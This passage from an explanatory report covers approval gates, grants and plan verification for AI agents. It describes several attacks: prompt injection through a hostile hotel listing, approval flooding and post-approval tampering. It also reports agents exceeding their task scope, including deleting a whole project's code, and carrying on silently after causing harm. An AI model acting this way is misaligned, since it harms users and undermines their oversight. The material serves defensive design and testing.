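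2. The gate computes the digest, which is the fingerprint of that standard form. ASU uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns data of any length into 256 bits. Changing one letter in a folder's name produces a completely different digest.
3. The gate stores the call and shows the card on the user's phone. The agent receives only a reference number. If the user agrees, the phone signs the digest with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the phone. The signature also covers the reference number and a nonce, which is a number the gate uses only once.
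4. When the agent asks to proceed, the gate marks the approval as used. It checks and changes the status in a single operation, so two requests arriving together can't both succeed.
5. The gate executes the call it stored in step 3.

In symbols, if Δ is the standard form of the call and H is SHA-256, the digest is h = H(Δ). The phone signs

c = H(label, h, reference number, nonce, g),

where the label identifies the type of approval and g is the digest of a grant, if the user chose to create one. The expiry time is part of Δ, so changing it would also change the digest.

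Suppose the agent returns after the approval with a list of 13 folders, including the tax folder. The new list has a different digest, so the gate reports a mismatch and runs nothing, not even the 12 deletions the user approved. If the agent sends only the reference number, the gate deletes the 12 folders on the stored list.

Limiting an approval to one use matters even when the action stays the same. The user might restore one of the folders from the archive on Thursday, and an agent that could reuse Tuesday's approval could delete that folder again. An expiry time covers the case where an approval goes unused for weeks and the user meanwhile starts working in one of the folders again.

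The standard form is easy to get slightly wrong. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also binds approvals to a digest, but it writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest if a program in another language checked them. That mismatch would block a legitimate action. Leaving an argument out of the standard form would be more dangerous, because two different actions could share a digest. ASU refuses calls that contain an argument it doesn't recognise.

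In simulated attacks, Kodathala and colleagues tried four kinds of change or reuse after an approval. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and none succeeded against ASU. The researchers describe this result as expected, since an approval for one exact call can't be reused for another. ASU took only about 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and about as long to verify the signature.

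### Payment codes tied to an amount and a payee

Payment regulators dealt with a similar problem before agents existed. Malicious software could change a €50 payment to a shop into a €5,000 payment to a stranger after the customer had approved it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" to prevent this. When a customer authenticates a remote payment, the provider must show them the amount and payee and generate a code specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, which the provider may accept only once. The provider must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering.

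The European Commission says the extra requirement is needed because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud. It does not prescribe a technology, but the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions.

A customer can also approve several payments together, and the code must then be specific to the total and the named payees. Under a literal reading, the code would still be valid if €100 were moved from one payee in the batch to another, because the total and the names would stay the same. A digest of the complete list would detect that change.

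The regulation has exceptions that resemble grants. A customer who sets up regular payments of the same amount to the same payee must authenticate at the start, but the provider may let later payments through without asking again. The provider may also skip authentication for remote payments of up to €30, as long as such payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or there have been no more than five in a row.

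An amount and a payee don't fully describe most other actions, so ASU includes every argument in the digest.

### Plans that Terraform refuses to run

Terraform is a tool from the company HashiCorp for setting up and changing servers and other computing infrastructure. It is a closer precedent for agents because its plans can contain many actions. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that the `plan` command lists what Terraform would create, change or delete, without doing any of it. A user can save the plan to a file and later pass it to the `apply` command, which makes only the listed changes. The file also records the configuration, the software versions and the state of the infrastructure when Terraform made the plan.

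Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if the state it was based on is out of date. A forum reply to kansberry, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains the check. Terraform keeps a series of records of the infrastructure's state, each with a higher number than the last. A saved plan contains an identifier for the series and the number of the record it was based on. Both must match the latest record when someone applies the plan.

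Terraform also checks the external components that a plan relies on. *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply* (Satish B, 2026) reports a case in which Terraform rejected a plan because its components differed from those in the current configuration.

These checks can be too strict or too loose. According to a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, Terraform can reject a plan even if nothing meaningful has changed, because it only compares records. By the same logic, a plan still passes if someone changes a server by hand, because Terraform's records stay the same.

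A stale plan should not be allowed to run, but people may still need to read it. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user of an older version of Terraform tried to reread a plan while Terraform was carrying it out. The work had already changed the state, so Terraform would not even display the plan.

HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, automatically discards a saved plan if another change reaches the infrastructure first. It may also discard plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*. The service also offers "speculative plans", which people can inspect but Terraform cannot apply.

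A saved plan fixes what will run, but it doesn't show that anybody approved it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats being given a saved plan as approval and doesn't prompt the user, even when the plan deletes things. A script could therefore create a plan and apply it without a person seeing it. A company that wants human approval has to add that step between creating the plan and applying it.

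An approval can also go out of date while the plan stays the same. When Fenoglio and colleagues turned off WebAgents' recheck before execution, the system caught only 52.9% of authorisation violations. The missed cases included consent that had expired or no longer matched the run.

### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues use the payment rules as a model for agents, but add requirements for things that a payment code doesn't cover. Their preprint lists seven properties:

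| Property | What it requires | In the storage task |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the agent | The agent can't read, forge, give or reuse an approval, or tamper with the screen | The agent can't answer "yes" for the user |
| Binding | Only the action with the signed digest can run | The gate refuses a list of 13 folders |
| Freshness and single use | Each approval expires and works at most once | The agent can't delete a restored folder with the old approval |
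| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the screen, and different actions look different | The card names all 12 folders |
| Verifiable record | Anyone with the user's public key can check what the phone signed | An auditor can confirm the signature without trusting the employer |
| Limits on grants | A grant fixes every argument except those the user explicitly left open within bounds, and it has a use limit and an expiry | Permission to delete one folder doesn't extend to another |
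| Resistance to flooding | The gate limits the number of requests, merges duplicates and blocks an agent after repeated refusals | The agent can't keep asking until the user gives in |

The last property is the hardest to achieve. In tests with a simulated approver who sometimes missed details, flooding succeeded every time when there were no limits and 45% to 60% of the time when there were. The limits give an attacker fewer attempts, but the approver can still make a mistake on any of them.

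### What ten agent runtimes enforce

Kodathala and colleagues then audited ten runtimes, which are mostly software libraries that developers use to build agents. They ran nine with a stand-in for the language model and examined the code of the tenth. Two libraries each had two features for asking a person, so the audit has 12 rows of results. The table gives the results from running the software.

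| Question | Rows measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approved action stay the same until it runs? | 8 | 3 passed, 1 was partial, 4 failed |
| Does an approval work only once? | 7 | 2 passed, 5 were partial |
| Does anything limit the number of requests in one run? | 7 | All 7 failed |

Three implementations passed the test of whether an approval is bound to the action that runs: the OpenAI Agents SDK, the Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, and a feature of the AutoGen library that asks before running code. Another passed partially because it resisted changes made through its normal interface but not changes to its stored data. Four failed because something other than the approver could change an action after approval, and the changed action would run. The researchers rated one of these failures as low in severity. One failing library still had the problem in two releases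 later than those an earlier report had listed as affected.

The five partial results for single use all occur because the approval has no nonce or expiry of its own, and the library records its use only as part of the agent's saved progress. Restoring an earlier save therefore makes the approval usable again. The researchers also concluded from the documentation and code that none of the runtimes produces a signed record that an outsider could verify.

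The audit tested each library's built-in approval feature. A careful developer can close several of the gaps. The audit left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which are proprietary. Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for these products but didn't run them, so the results don't show whether the best-known coding agents have the same problems.

Strong binding is practical, though. In the same preprint, Microsoft's toolkit rejected an action that had changed after approval, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every attempt to break the limits in its signed permissions. The preprint presents ASU mainly as a reference design for comparison and states that none of its cryptography is new.

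### What the proofs assume

Tests can only cover the attacks that researchers think of. Kodathala and colleagues therefore modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that either proves a statement about a security protocol or finds an attack that breaks it. In the model, the agent can choose any call, read everything the gate returns to it, and send the gate any message. The proofs hold for any number of sessions, but some of them rely on three assumptions:

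- The person decides from the facts on the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the holder of the user's device can register the user's first passkey.
- The web page that asks the phone to sign shows the card for the action that the phone will actually sign. This is necessary because the phone's signing system doesn't display that action itself.

The guarantee that an approval works only once needs none of these assumptions. Proving that the user's phone signed the exact action requires the second, and proving that the person approved that action requires all three. With any one assumption removed, Tamarin found an attack on at least one guarantee that depended on it.

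If the first assumption fails and the user believes a false explanation, the signature is still valid, and an auditor could later confirm it. A signed record therefore shows what the phone signed without showing whether the user understood it.

The first assumption is the weakest, because most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command that was plainly visible. The proofs also cover only a simplified model, so they can't rule out a bug in ASU's roughly 5,600 lines of code.

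### Does a second device help?

ASU sends approval requests to the user's phone, as banks often do. Kodathala and colleagues compared it with a version that showed the same trusted card on the computer running the agent, with no phone and no signature. The second device added no measurable benefit, as results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo test.

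The three differences came from grants, because only the phone version let the user tick "allow similar". This option cut one attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver sometimes overlooked details. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver sometimes approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

The main benefit of a phone is that it should help if malicious software takes over the computer, but these experiments couldn't show this. The simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display, so a card on that computer was as trustworthy as one on the phone. The phone's passkey also produces the record that an outsider can check. Both are reasonable arguments for using a phone to approve large payments, or where a company must later prove who approved what. It is unknown whether people read more carefully on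 a separate device, because the experiments didn't test this on people.

### Effects that the approved text does not name

Binding an approval to a command doesn't protect against routine-looking commands that run other code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example in which `cargo build`, which turns source code into a working program, runs a script from a malicious component. The script reads the user's key for logging in to other computers and changes the user's settings. The digest would still have matched, because the gate would have run the exact command the user approved.

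In 52 of the study's 290 reports, a safety filter judged a command by its text and missed what it would do. Users could not rely on the agent to tell them afterwards either, because it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks where its reaction was known. The reports were mostly public complaints and security reports, so they show how such failures happen but not how common they are. Wang (2026) found in *Approval Laundering* that checking a call's recorded fields did not significantly reduce this kind of divergence between the approved text and its effects.

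A gate could tie an approval to a digest of the script that the command will run, as well as to the command itself, so that editing the script afterwards would cancel the approval. But the script might still download further code when it runs, which the digest would not cover.

The storage task has a simpler version of the same problem. If a colleague saves a new document in one of the 12 folders after the approval, the folder's path and the digest stay the same, so the gate would delete the new document too. To prevent this, the gate could also record the folder's contents and refuse the deletion if they had changed, much as Terraform compares state records. The user would then have to approve again whenever someone changed a file in the folder, even trivially.

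Another approach is to let the command run but hold back its effects. The filesystem study's researchers built YoloFS, which stages an agent's changes, keeping them separate from the user's real files. The user reviews which files the agent created, changed, renamed or deleted, then commits or discards the changes. The agent can't commit them itself. For the storage task, the user would see the new document in the list of deletions, even though its name wasn't in the command.

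Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the agent thought the changes seemed to fit the task, but they remained staged, so a user could still have rejected them. Agents also completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user. The researchers designed these tests themselves, and the results don't show that people would spot a harmful change in a long list.

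An agent that has read a password may already have sent it elsewhere, and staging can't undo that. YoloFS therefore requires permission before the agent opens sensitive files. YoloFS works only on files, so it can't hold back a payment or recall an email.

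## Can approving a whole plan authorise its steps?

Approving a plan can authorise its steps if software turns the plan into a grant that specifies the permitted tools, targets and number of uses, and the execution gate checks every tool call against that grant. The approved text or diagram isn't enough on its own, because it rarely states these limits and the agent may depart from it when something goes wrong. Several research systems now derive limits from a task or a plan. They block most or all of the violations in their own tests, but all depend on an accurate description of the task and the tools.

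### Why approve a plan once?

The main argument for approving a whole plan is that approving every step wears people out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that an agent may carry out hundreds of file operations and shell commands on a user's computer. Frequent prompts hold up the work, and users often respond by approving everything blindly or turning the prompts off. Sandboxes can make this worse. When one blocks an ordinary command, some products ask to run it again outside the sandbox, and repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox entirely. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

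A plan can also show information that separate prompts leave out. If the storage agent asks about 12 folders one at a time, the user can't tell from the third prompt that nine more will follow, or how much space the whole job will free. Zhou and Zhang argue that several tool calls may carry out one user decision, so a new call needs no new approval if it stays within that decision. They suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited request and saving the user's attention for proposals that would widen the agent's permissions.

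However, approving a whole plan makes a single decision more consequential. In the largest study of displayed plans, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. If someone carelessly approves a plan, that approval covers all 12 folders instead of one.

### Rules that users write in advance

People can also reduce the number of prompts by setting general rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules in a preregistered experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which included sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant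 tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The share of overreach blocked in this last group was calculated from the published counts.

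| Who decides | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts that people approved | Prompts per person | Total time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model first, then the person | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The person's own rules | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 | 129 s, including setting the rules |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with model review, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules may have saved time, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no saving.

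The rules had little effect because participants rarely used them to allow or forbid actions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group ran because the participant had approved a prompt.

Choosing "ask" so often was reasonable. The category "delete something" covered both a deletion that the day's tasks required and one that they didn't, so "never" would have blocked useful work and "allow" would have let the agent delete the timesheet.

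It is harder to explain why this group then approved two-thirds of the overreach prompts. People who had chosen "never" didn't see prompts for that category, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole difference, because the share of overreach blocked also counts everything "never" rules stopped. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

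The groups may have differed in other ways too, since Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. The study also doesn't show that prompts stay effective over a working day. The people who saw the most prompts blocked the most overreach, but they saw only 18 in a session of about 11 minutes.

These results suggest that people may avoid deciding in advance if the only choices are broad ones. They don't show how well plan approval would work, because an approved plan is much more specific than a rule about all deletions.

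### Choosing a plan that needs less authority

The authority an agent needs depends on the plan it chooses. Zhou and Zhang point out that a system can give an agent exactly the permissions its plan requires and still give it too many, because another plan might do the job with fewer.

Suppose the storage agent could free space in one of two ways. It could search all 40 folders and delete every file that nobody has opened for a year, or it could move the 12 unused folders to another disk, from which the user could restore them for 30 days.

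| | Deletion plan | Move plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must read | The dates of every file in 40 folders | The names and dates of 40 folders |
| What the agent must be able to change | Delete files in any of the 40 folders | Move 12 named folders to one destination |
| Space freed | 60 GB | 50 GB |
| Worst result within these permissions | Permanent loss of files from all 40 folders | 12 folders in the wrong place until somebody restores them |

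The deletion plan needs delete rights on all 40 folders because the agent hasn't yet located the old files. The task itself requires none of those rights if 50 GB is enough.

Zhou and Zhang express this as a search. Let *g* be the goal, *q* the quality the user requires, and Π_q(*g*) the set of plans that achieve it. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set that the agent already has. The agent should first look for a plan such that

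π ∈ Π_q(*g*) and A(π) ⊆ G.

If the user needs 50 GB, and G lets the agent read folder details and move folders to recoverable storage, the move plan qualifies but the deletion plan doesn't, because G contains no delete rights. If the user needs 55 GB, the move plan frees too little space, so no plan qualifies. The agent could then ask for a specific extra permission, offer to free 50 GB instead, or ask the user what else it could remove.

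The order of these steps affects what the user learns. If the agent shows only the deletion plan and asks for the permissions that plan needs, the task appears to require delete rights. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that approval screens explain what extra access a request would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

Public reports of file damage show why narrower permissions matter. In 50 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent understood the task but went beyond its scope. One agent deleted all of a project's code after a user asked it to delete only the files it had created. Among reports of harm or demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved losses that could not be fully reversed. A gate that permits an agent only to move 12 folders will block a deletion, although the agent can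 still move the wrong folders.

Sometimes each plan needs a permission that the other doesn't. If another company runs the recoverable storage, moving the tax folder there reveals its contents to that company. Deleting the folder reveals nothing, but the user can't get it back. A user might reasonably prefer either risk, so the agent should show both plans and the permissions each needs.

An agent also has to gather information before it can compare plans. Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorisation, in which the user first permits limited exploration and then decides whether to approve the resulting plan. Here, the user would first let the agent read only the folders' names and dates. After seeing the list of 12, the user would decide whether the agent may move anything.

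### From an approved plan to a grant

Once the user has chosen the move plan, a product could turn it into permissions as follows:

1. The user accepts version 3 of the plan.
2. Trusted software writes a grant. It names the move tool, the full paths of the 12 folders and the one permitted destination. It allows one move per folder and expires at midnight.
3. The user reads the grant and authorises it.
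4. The gate stores the grant and compares every tool call with it.

The gate would block any attempt to move a thirteenth folder or delete anything. It never reads the diagram, so redrawing the boxes would not change the permissions. The grant also lets the agent choose the order of the moves, unlike an approval bound to the digest of a single call.

The limits can get lost when one system passes them to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the software records this correctly. But it then issues the agent a credential that permits sending mail without restricting the content or recipient. The credential is valid, so the mail service would let the agent send anything to Bob. For the storage task, the equivalent mistake would be to give the agent general write access to the backup disk. The technical controls should therefore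 allow only what the user approved.

Limits can also fail when several agents share them. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits the purchase of one item. The agent delegates the task to two helpers, each with permission to buy one, so together they can buy two. A retry can also cause a second purchase if the original request succeeded but its confirmation never arrived. To prevent both problems, the software has to reserve part of the shared limit before each purchase and recognise repeated attempts at the same purchase. If the recoverable storage were a paid service with a spending limit, the storage agent's helpers could overspend in the same way.

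Finally, the software has to determine which tools a limit covers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories, such as "delete", based on their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules on 120 tools, many deliberately hard to classify, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to act as a security boundary by itself. A grant that names one tool avoids this sorting, but somebody still has to know what that tool does.

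### An authorisation graph made in a clean context

A graph can hold permissions if it comes from a source that the agent can't influence. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes AuthGraph, which compares two graphs. Before the agent starts, a separate planning model draws an authorisation graph from the user's request and the list of available tools. This model receives no emails, files or web pages, so hostile instructions hidden in them can't affect the graph. Another model later draws the second graph, which shows what the agent did and where it got its information.

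The authorisation graph lists the tool calls that the task should need. It also states where the important arguments in each call may come from, such as the user's own words or the results of a particular tool. AuthGraph then makes three checks:

- If the agent has finished every expected step and calls a tool that the graph doesn't authorise, the system blocks the call.
- If the agent calls an unexpected tool earlier, a language model judges whether the call is a harmless extra step or looks like the result of an attack.
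- If the tool is permitted, the system checks whether each important argument came from a permitted source. It searches the original text of that source first and consults a language model if it finds no match.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A malicious hotel listing contains an instruction to book flight "EVIL-123". The agent is allowed to book flights, but the authorisation graph requires the flight number to come from the flight search. This number came from the hotel search, so AuthGraph detects the substitution.

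Wang and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 40% | 79% |
| AgentDojo, AuthGraph | 1% | 76% |
| AgentDyn, no defence | 39% | 53% |
| AgentDyn, AuthGraph | 2% | 51% |

Turning off any one of the three checks raised the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to between 12% and 21%. The system increased the time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and used about four times as much text. It also interfered more with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, whose completion rate on AgentDyn tasks fell from 50% to 37%. Both models date from 2024, so the figures for current agents could be quite different.

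AuthGraph infers the user's permission, since nobody approves the authorisation graph. It protects that inference from hostile files but can't correct a misunderstanding of the request. If the planning model treated "free up space" as permission to delete, it would put a delete step in the graph, and AuthGraph would then allow the agent's deletions. Asking the user to approve the graph could catch this mistake, but would give them one more thing to review.

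Checking where a value came from also doesn't show that the agent chose the right one. The storage agent's folder listing contains all 40 names. If a hostile note inside one folder told the agent to move the tax folder, that name would match the listing and probably pass the check. The researchers acknowledge that AuthGraph similarly can't detect false information in the source it has been told to rely on.

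The planning model can't always foresee every step. For a request such as "reply to urgent emails", it marks a point where it will plan again and lists the tools that later steps may use. When the agent reaches that point, the planning model reads the emails and writes the remaining steps. Its context is no longer clean, so a hostile email could influence these steps. The system limits the damage by checking that they use only the listed tools.

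Some users explicitly tell an agent to act on what a file contains, for example by inviting whoever is named in it. If an attacker changes the name, the researchers attribute the result to the user's decision to trust the file. About 40% of AgentDyn's tasks include such an instruction. Attacks got past AuthGraph in two of 60 such samples, and the researchers left both out of their results. Defining these actions as authorised is defensible, but the user would still have invited someone they didn't intend to.

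### Plans checked against written rules

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, start from an organisation's policy instead of a model's reading of one request. A language model drafts formal versions of the rules and people correct them, which took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks tested. A rule for the storage agent might be that it must confirm that an archive copy opens before it deletes the original. In symbols, for every deletion *d* there must be a check *c* such that

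*c* ≺ *d*, folder(*c*) = folder(*d*) and result(*c*) = true,

where ≺ means "happens before".

The agent writes its plan in a small programming language that allows branches, such as one for a copy that won't open. Dafny, a program that proves statements about code, then checks whether every tool will get valid inputs, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path through it follows the rules. If a proof fails, the agent learns which rule caused the problem and revises the plan, up to eight times in the tests. A plan that went straight from copying to deletion would fail because it doesn't check the copies.

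In Soteria's strict mode, only fully verified plans can run, and the agent can make only the tool calls that the plan permits at each point. In its looser mode, the agent receives the plan as guidance and may depart from it, while a monitor checks each proposed call against the rules.

Suppose an airline customer asks an agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation. Strict mode blocks the lookup, while the looser mode allows it because reading a reservation breaks no rule. So the verified plan grants permission only in strict mode. In the looser mode, the agent's permissions come from the rules, whatever the plan contains.

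The main tests covered 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and office or file work, with four language models. They appear to have used the looser mode, since the full system included the monitor. Soteria had no rule violations with any model, whereas the other methods avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks, counting tasks they failed to complete. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. The corresponding figures for office and file tasks were 18.6% and 11.6%.

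The absence of violations is limited evidence that the plans helped, because the monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used to count violations. The researchers also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The higher success rate is better evidence, since blocking bad calls alone would not complete a task.

Plan verification alone prevented few violations. On the 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with unverified plans and 10 with verification. It committed 12 with reusable sub-plans for common procedures added, and only the monitor eliminated violations. The sub-plans did make plans easier to verify, as 65 of 68 passed with them and 38 of 60 without.

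Soteria also cost more in conversations, where the agent makes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without any safeguards. Office and file tasks, which need only one plan, cost $0.43 with Soteria and $0.97 without safeguards.

The proofs assume that each tool works as described. The verifier also rejects plans that loop back to an earlier step. Most importantly for authorisation, a verified plan follows the organisation's rules but may not be what the user wants. For example, Soteria could verify a plan to cancel a reservation that the customer wants to keep.

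### Subgoals the agent invents later

Agents on long tasks often create subgoals that nobody saw when approving the plan. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes treating each new subgoal as a request for authorisation.

One paper describes an agent repairing a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version, record a review, and send public traffic to the selected version, but it must not send public traffic to a version that hasn't been reviewed. The call that redirects traffic is identical whether or not the agent has recorded a review, so a gate that checks each call alone can't distinguish the safe case from the unsafe one.

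In their system, a person first approves a structured contract for the whole task. It states which sequences of actions are permitted, which results are forbidden, which resources the agent may use, what it must do along the way, and what counts as finished. Before a new subgoal becomes active, a checker outside the agent compares it with the part of the contract that remains. If *t* is the sequence of actions so far, L the set of sequences that the contract permits, K_p what the parent goal still allows and K what the new subgoal could lead to, then the checker requires

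K ⊆ K_p ∩ {*u* : *tu* ∈ L}.

In words, everything the subgoal could lead to must fit within its parent goal and must also be permitted after what the agent has already done. The checker can give four answers:

- **Allow** makes the subgoal active.
- **Deny** means that the subgoal would break the contract.
- **Indeterminate** means that the checker can't tell, so the subgoal stays blocked.
- **Reauthorise** means that the policy or the relevant facts have changed since the agent prepared its request.

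The system then checks each action again just before it runs. The text the agent writes to justify a subgoal does not affect the decision.

For the storage task, the contract might require 50 GB of free space and forbid deletion. The checker would deny a subgoal to delete the last five folders, and also one that marked the task as finished at 30 GB. The second kind of drift is less obvious because the agent would have done nothing forbidden.

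The researchers wrote 48 pairs of cases, each with a harmless version and one in which the agent drifted from its task. Their system prevented every forbidden result and completed every harmless version. A strong alternative, which had the full history and checked every future sequence of actions, allowed all the actions in 11 of the drifted cases. In those cases, the problem involved resources, outdated information or missing evidence for combining subgoals.

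These results show that the software follows its rules on prepared cases. The cases ran from scripts, so the tests don't measure how often a live agent would propose a useful subgoal that the checker can't assess. Zhu and Wang also prove that the agent can't exceed the contract, provided that every action passes through the gate, the software describes the actions' effects accurately, and one person or organisation is in charge of the task.

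Somebody also has to write the contract, because the system doesn't translate a request like "free up space" into permitted sequences and forbidden results. It would therefore suit a company that runs the same task every day better than a person with a single request.

Combining subgoals can also make them too complex to check. Two subgoals with six steps each can interleave in 924 ways, and three in about 17 million. The researchers' software allows a combined subgoal at most 256 possible continuations, so it would reject both combinations unless the agent fixed more of the steps' order beforehand.

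### When the plan changes halfway

Suppose the user has authorised the move plan, and the agent has moved seven of the 12 folders when the recoverable storage fills up. The agent proposes to delete the other five. The system could stop and ask the user, check the new step against fixed limits, or let the agent continue under the old approval. The table compares these responses for the deletion and for three milder changes, assuming the grant names two backup disks as permitted destinations.

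| New step | Stop and ask again | Check against fixed limits | Continue under the old approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the five folders in a different order | Asks | Allows | Runs |
| Move them to the other backup disk | Asks | Allows | Runs |
| Move them to an outside company's storage | Asks | Refuses | Runs |
| Delete them | Asks | Refuses | Runs |

**Asking again** lets the user consider something nobody foresaw. Work stops until they answer, so a job that starts in the evening may not finish until morning. Asking about every change also brings back the constant prompts that plan approval was supposed to avoid, and people may agree too easily, as many of Yan's participants did. Asking is worth the delay when a change would permit a new kind of effect, especially one that is permanent or reveals information to somebody new. The request should show what has changed and that the agent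 has already moved seven folders, because the user may prefer to stop there.

**Checking against fixed limits** lets the agent work without interrupting the user. AuthGraph, Soteria, and Zhu and Wang's system all do this in some form. Somebody has to set the limits beforehand, and the gate can't protect anything the limits leave out. If one of the five folders holds the tax papers, limits that cover only folder names and destinations won't stop the agent from moving it. The gate may also refuse a harmless alternative, such as compressing the folders where they are. This approach is reasonable when mistakes are easy to undo and the limits cover what the user cares about most.

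Approving a whole plan also leaves the agent some choices. Zhou and Zhang distinguish making a choice within a grant of permission from expanding the grant. A report that one backup disk is full is good evidence for using the other, because the user has already permitted both. The same report can't authorise a deletion the user hasn't permitted, even if it explains why the agent wants one.

**Continuing under the old approval** asks nothing more of the user at the time, but they could agree to a recoverable move and end up with a permanent deletion. It is defensible when only the order of the actions changes. Repeating a failed action needs more care. If the eighth move timed out, the agent should check whether the folder arrived before trying again, because a second attempt could overwrite a good copy with an incomplete one.

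A product can combine these responses by letting the agent continue within the grant and asking the user only when a step falls outside it. If the user agrees to the deletion, the new permission should name the five folders and expire when the task ends. The seven folders that have already moved should remain recoverable.

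## How can a team test that display and authorisation are separate?

A team can test the separation by running its product on a copy of the real system, using every control on the plan display, and comparing the results with the gate's records. Six checks cover the software, but the team also needs to test with people, because software that enforces every decision correctly can still lead reviewers to approve bad plans.

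### Preparing the test

For the storage task, the team could create 40 dummy folders, a dummy archive and a stand-in email service that records messages without sending them. The team also needs a complete log from the gate. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, sets a usable standard for this log. Every attempted tool call needs a recorded permission decision, and every call that runs also needs records of its start and its completion or failure.

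A script should replace the language model in most checks, because it can make calls in combinations that a live model rarely chooses. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval features of agent libraries this way and defined what would count as a violation before each run. One fault Khan found appears only when the agent requests an action that needs approval in the same turn as another action. GPT-4o did this in 14% of runs, while one DeepSeek model never did it in 975 runs. A team that tested only with that DeepSeek model could miss the fault and then encounter it after switching models.

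The team should run each check twice from the same starting state, once with the user approving and once with the user refusing. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used two trivial programs to show why both runs are needed. A program that refused everything prevented all 100 forbidden effects but completed none of the 100 approved actions, while one that ran everything completed all 100 approved actions but also caused all 100 forbidden effects.

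### Six checks, in order

| Check | What the team does | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the controls | Uses every button, menu and edit field, and reads the gate's permissions before and after | Only controls labelled as permissions change any, and only by the stated amount | Opening a plan widens a permission, or "Reject" has no effect |
| 2. Preview | Opens, expands and simulates plans while recording network traffic and file changes | Nothing changes and nothing leaves the test system | Any change to a file, or any outgoing message |
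| 3. Edit | Approves the deletion of 12 folders, then adds a folder or removes the tax folder | The gate holds the deletion until the user approves the new list | Any folder disappears before the new approval |
| 4. Restart | Stops the product while the deletion awaits an answer, then restarts it | Nothing runs during the pause, finished steps stay finished, and the deletion runs once if the user approves it | A step runs early, runs twice or never runs |
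| 5. Expiry | Leaves an approval unused until after its deadline | The gate refuses the deletion and the display shows "expired" | The deletion runs, or the display still shows "authorised" |
| 6. Compare | Lists the folders with a separate program after the run | The listing matches the display and the gate's log | The display reports a deletion that the listing contradicts |

The other checks depend on the first. If a click on "Reject" never reaches the gate, the team can't trust anything that happens after the click.

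### Buttons that never reach the gate

To trace the controls, the team lists them all, including keyboard shortcuts, and writes beside each one the permission it should change. For most controls the entry will be "none".

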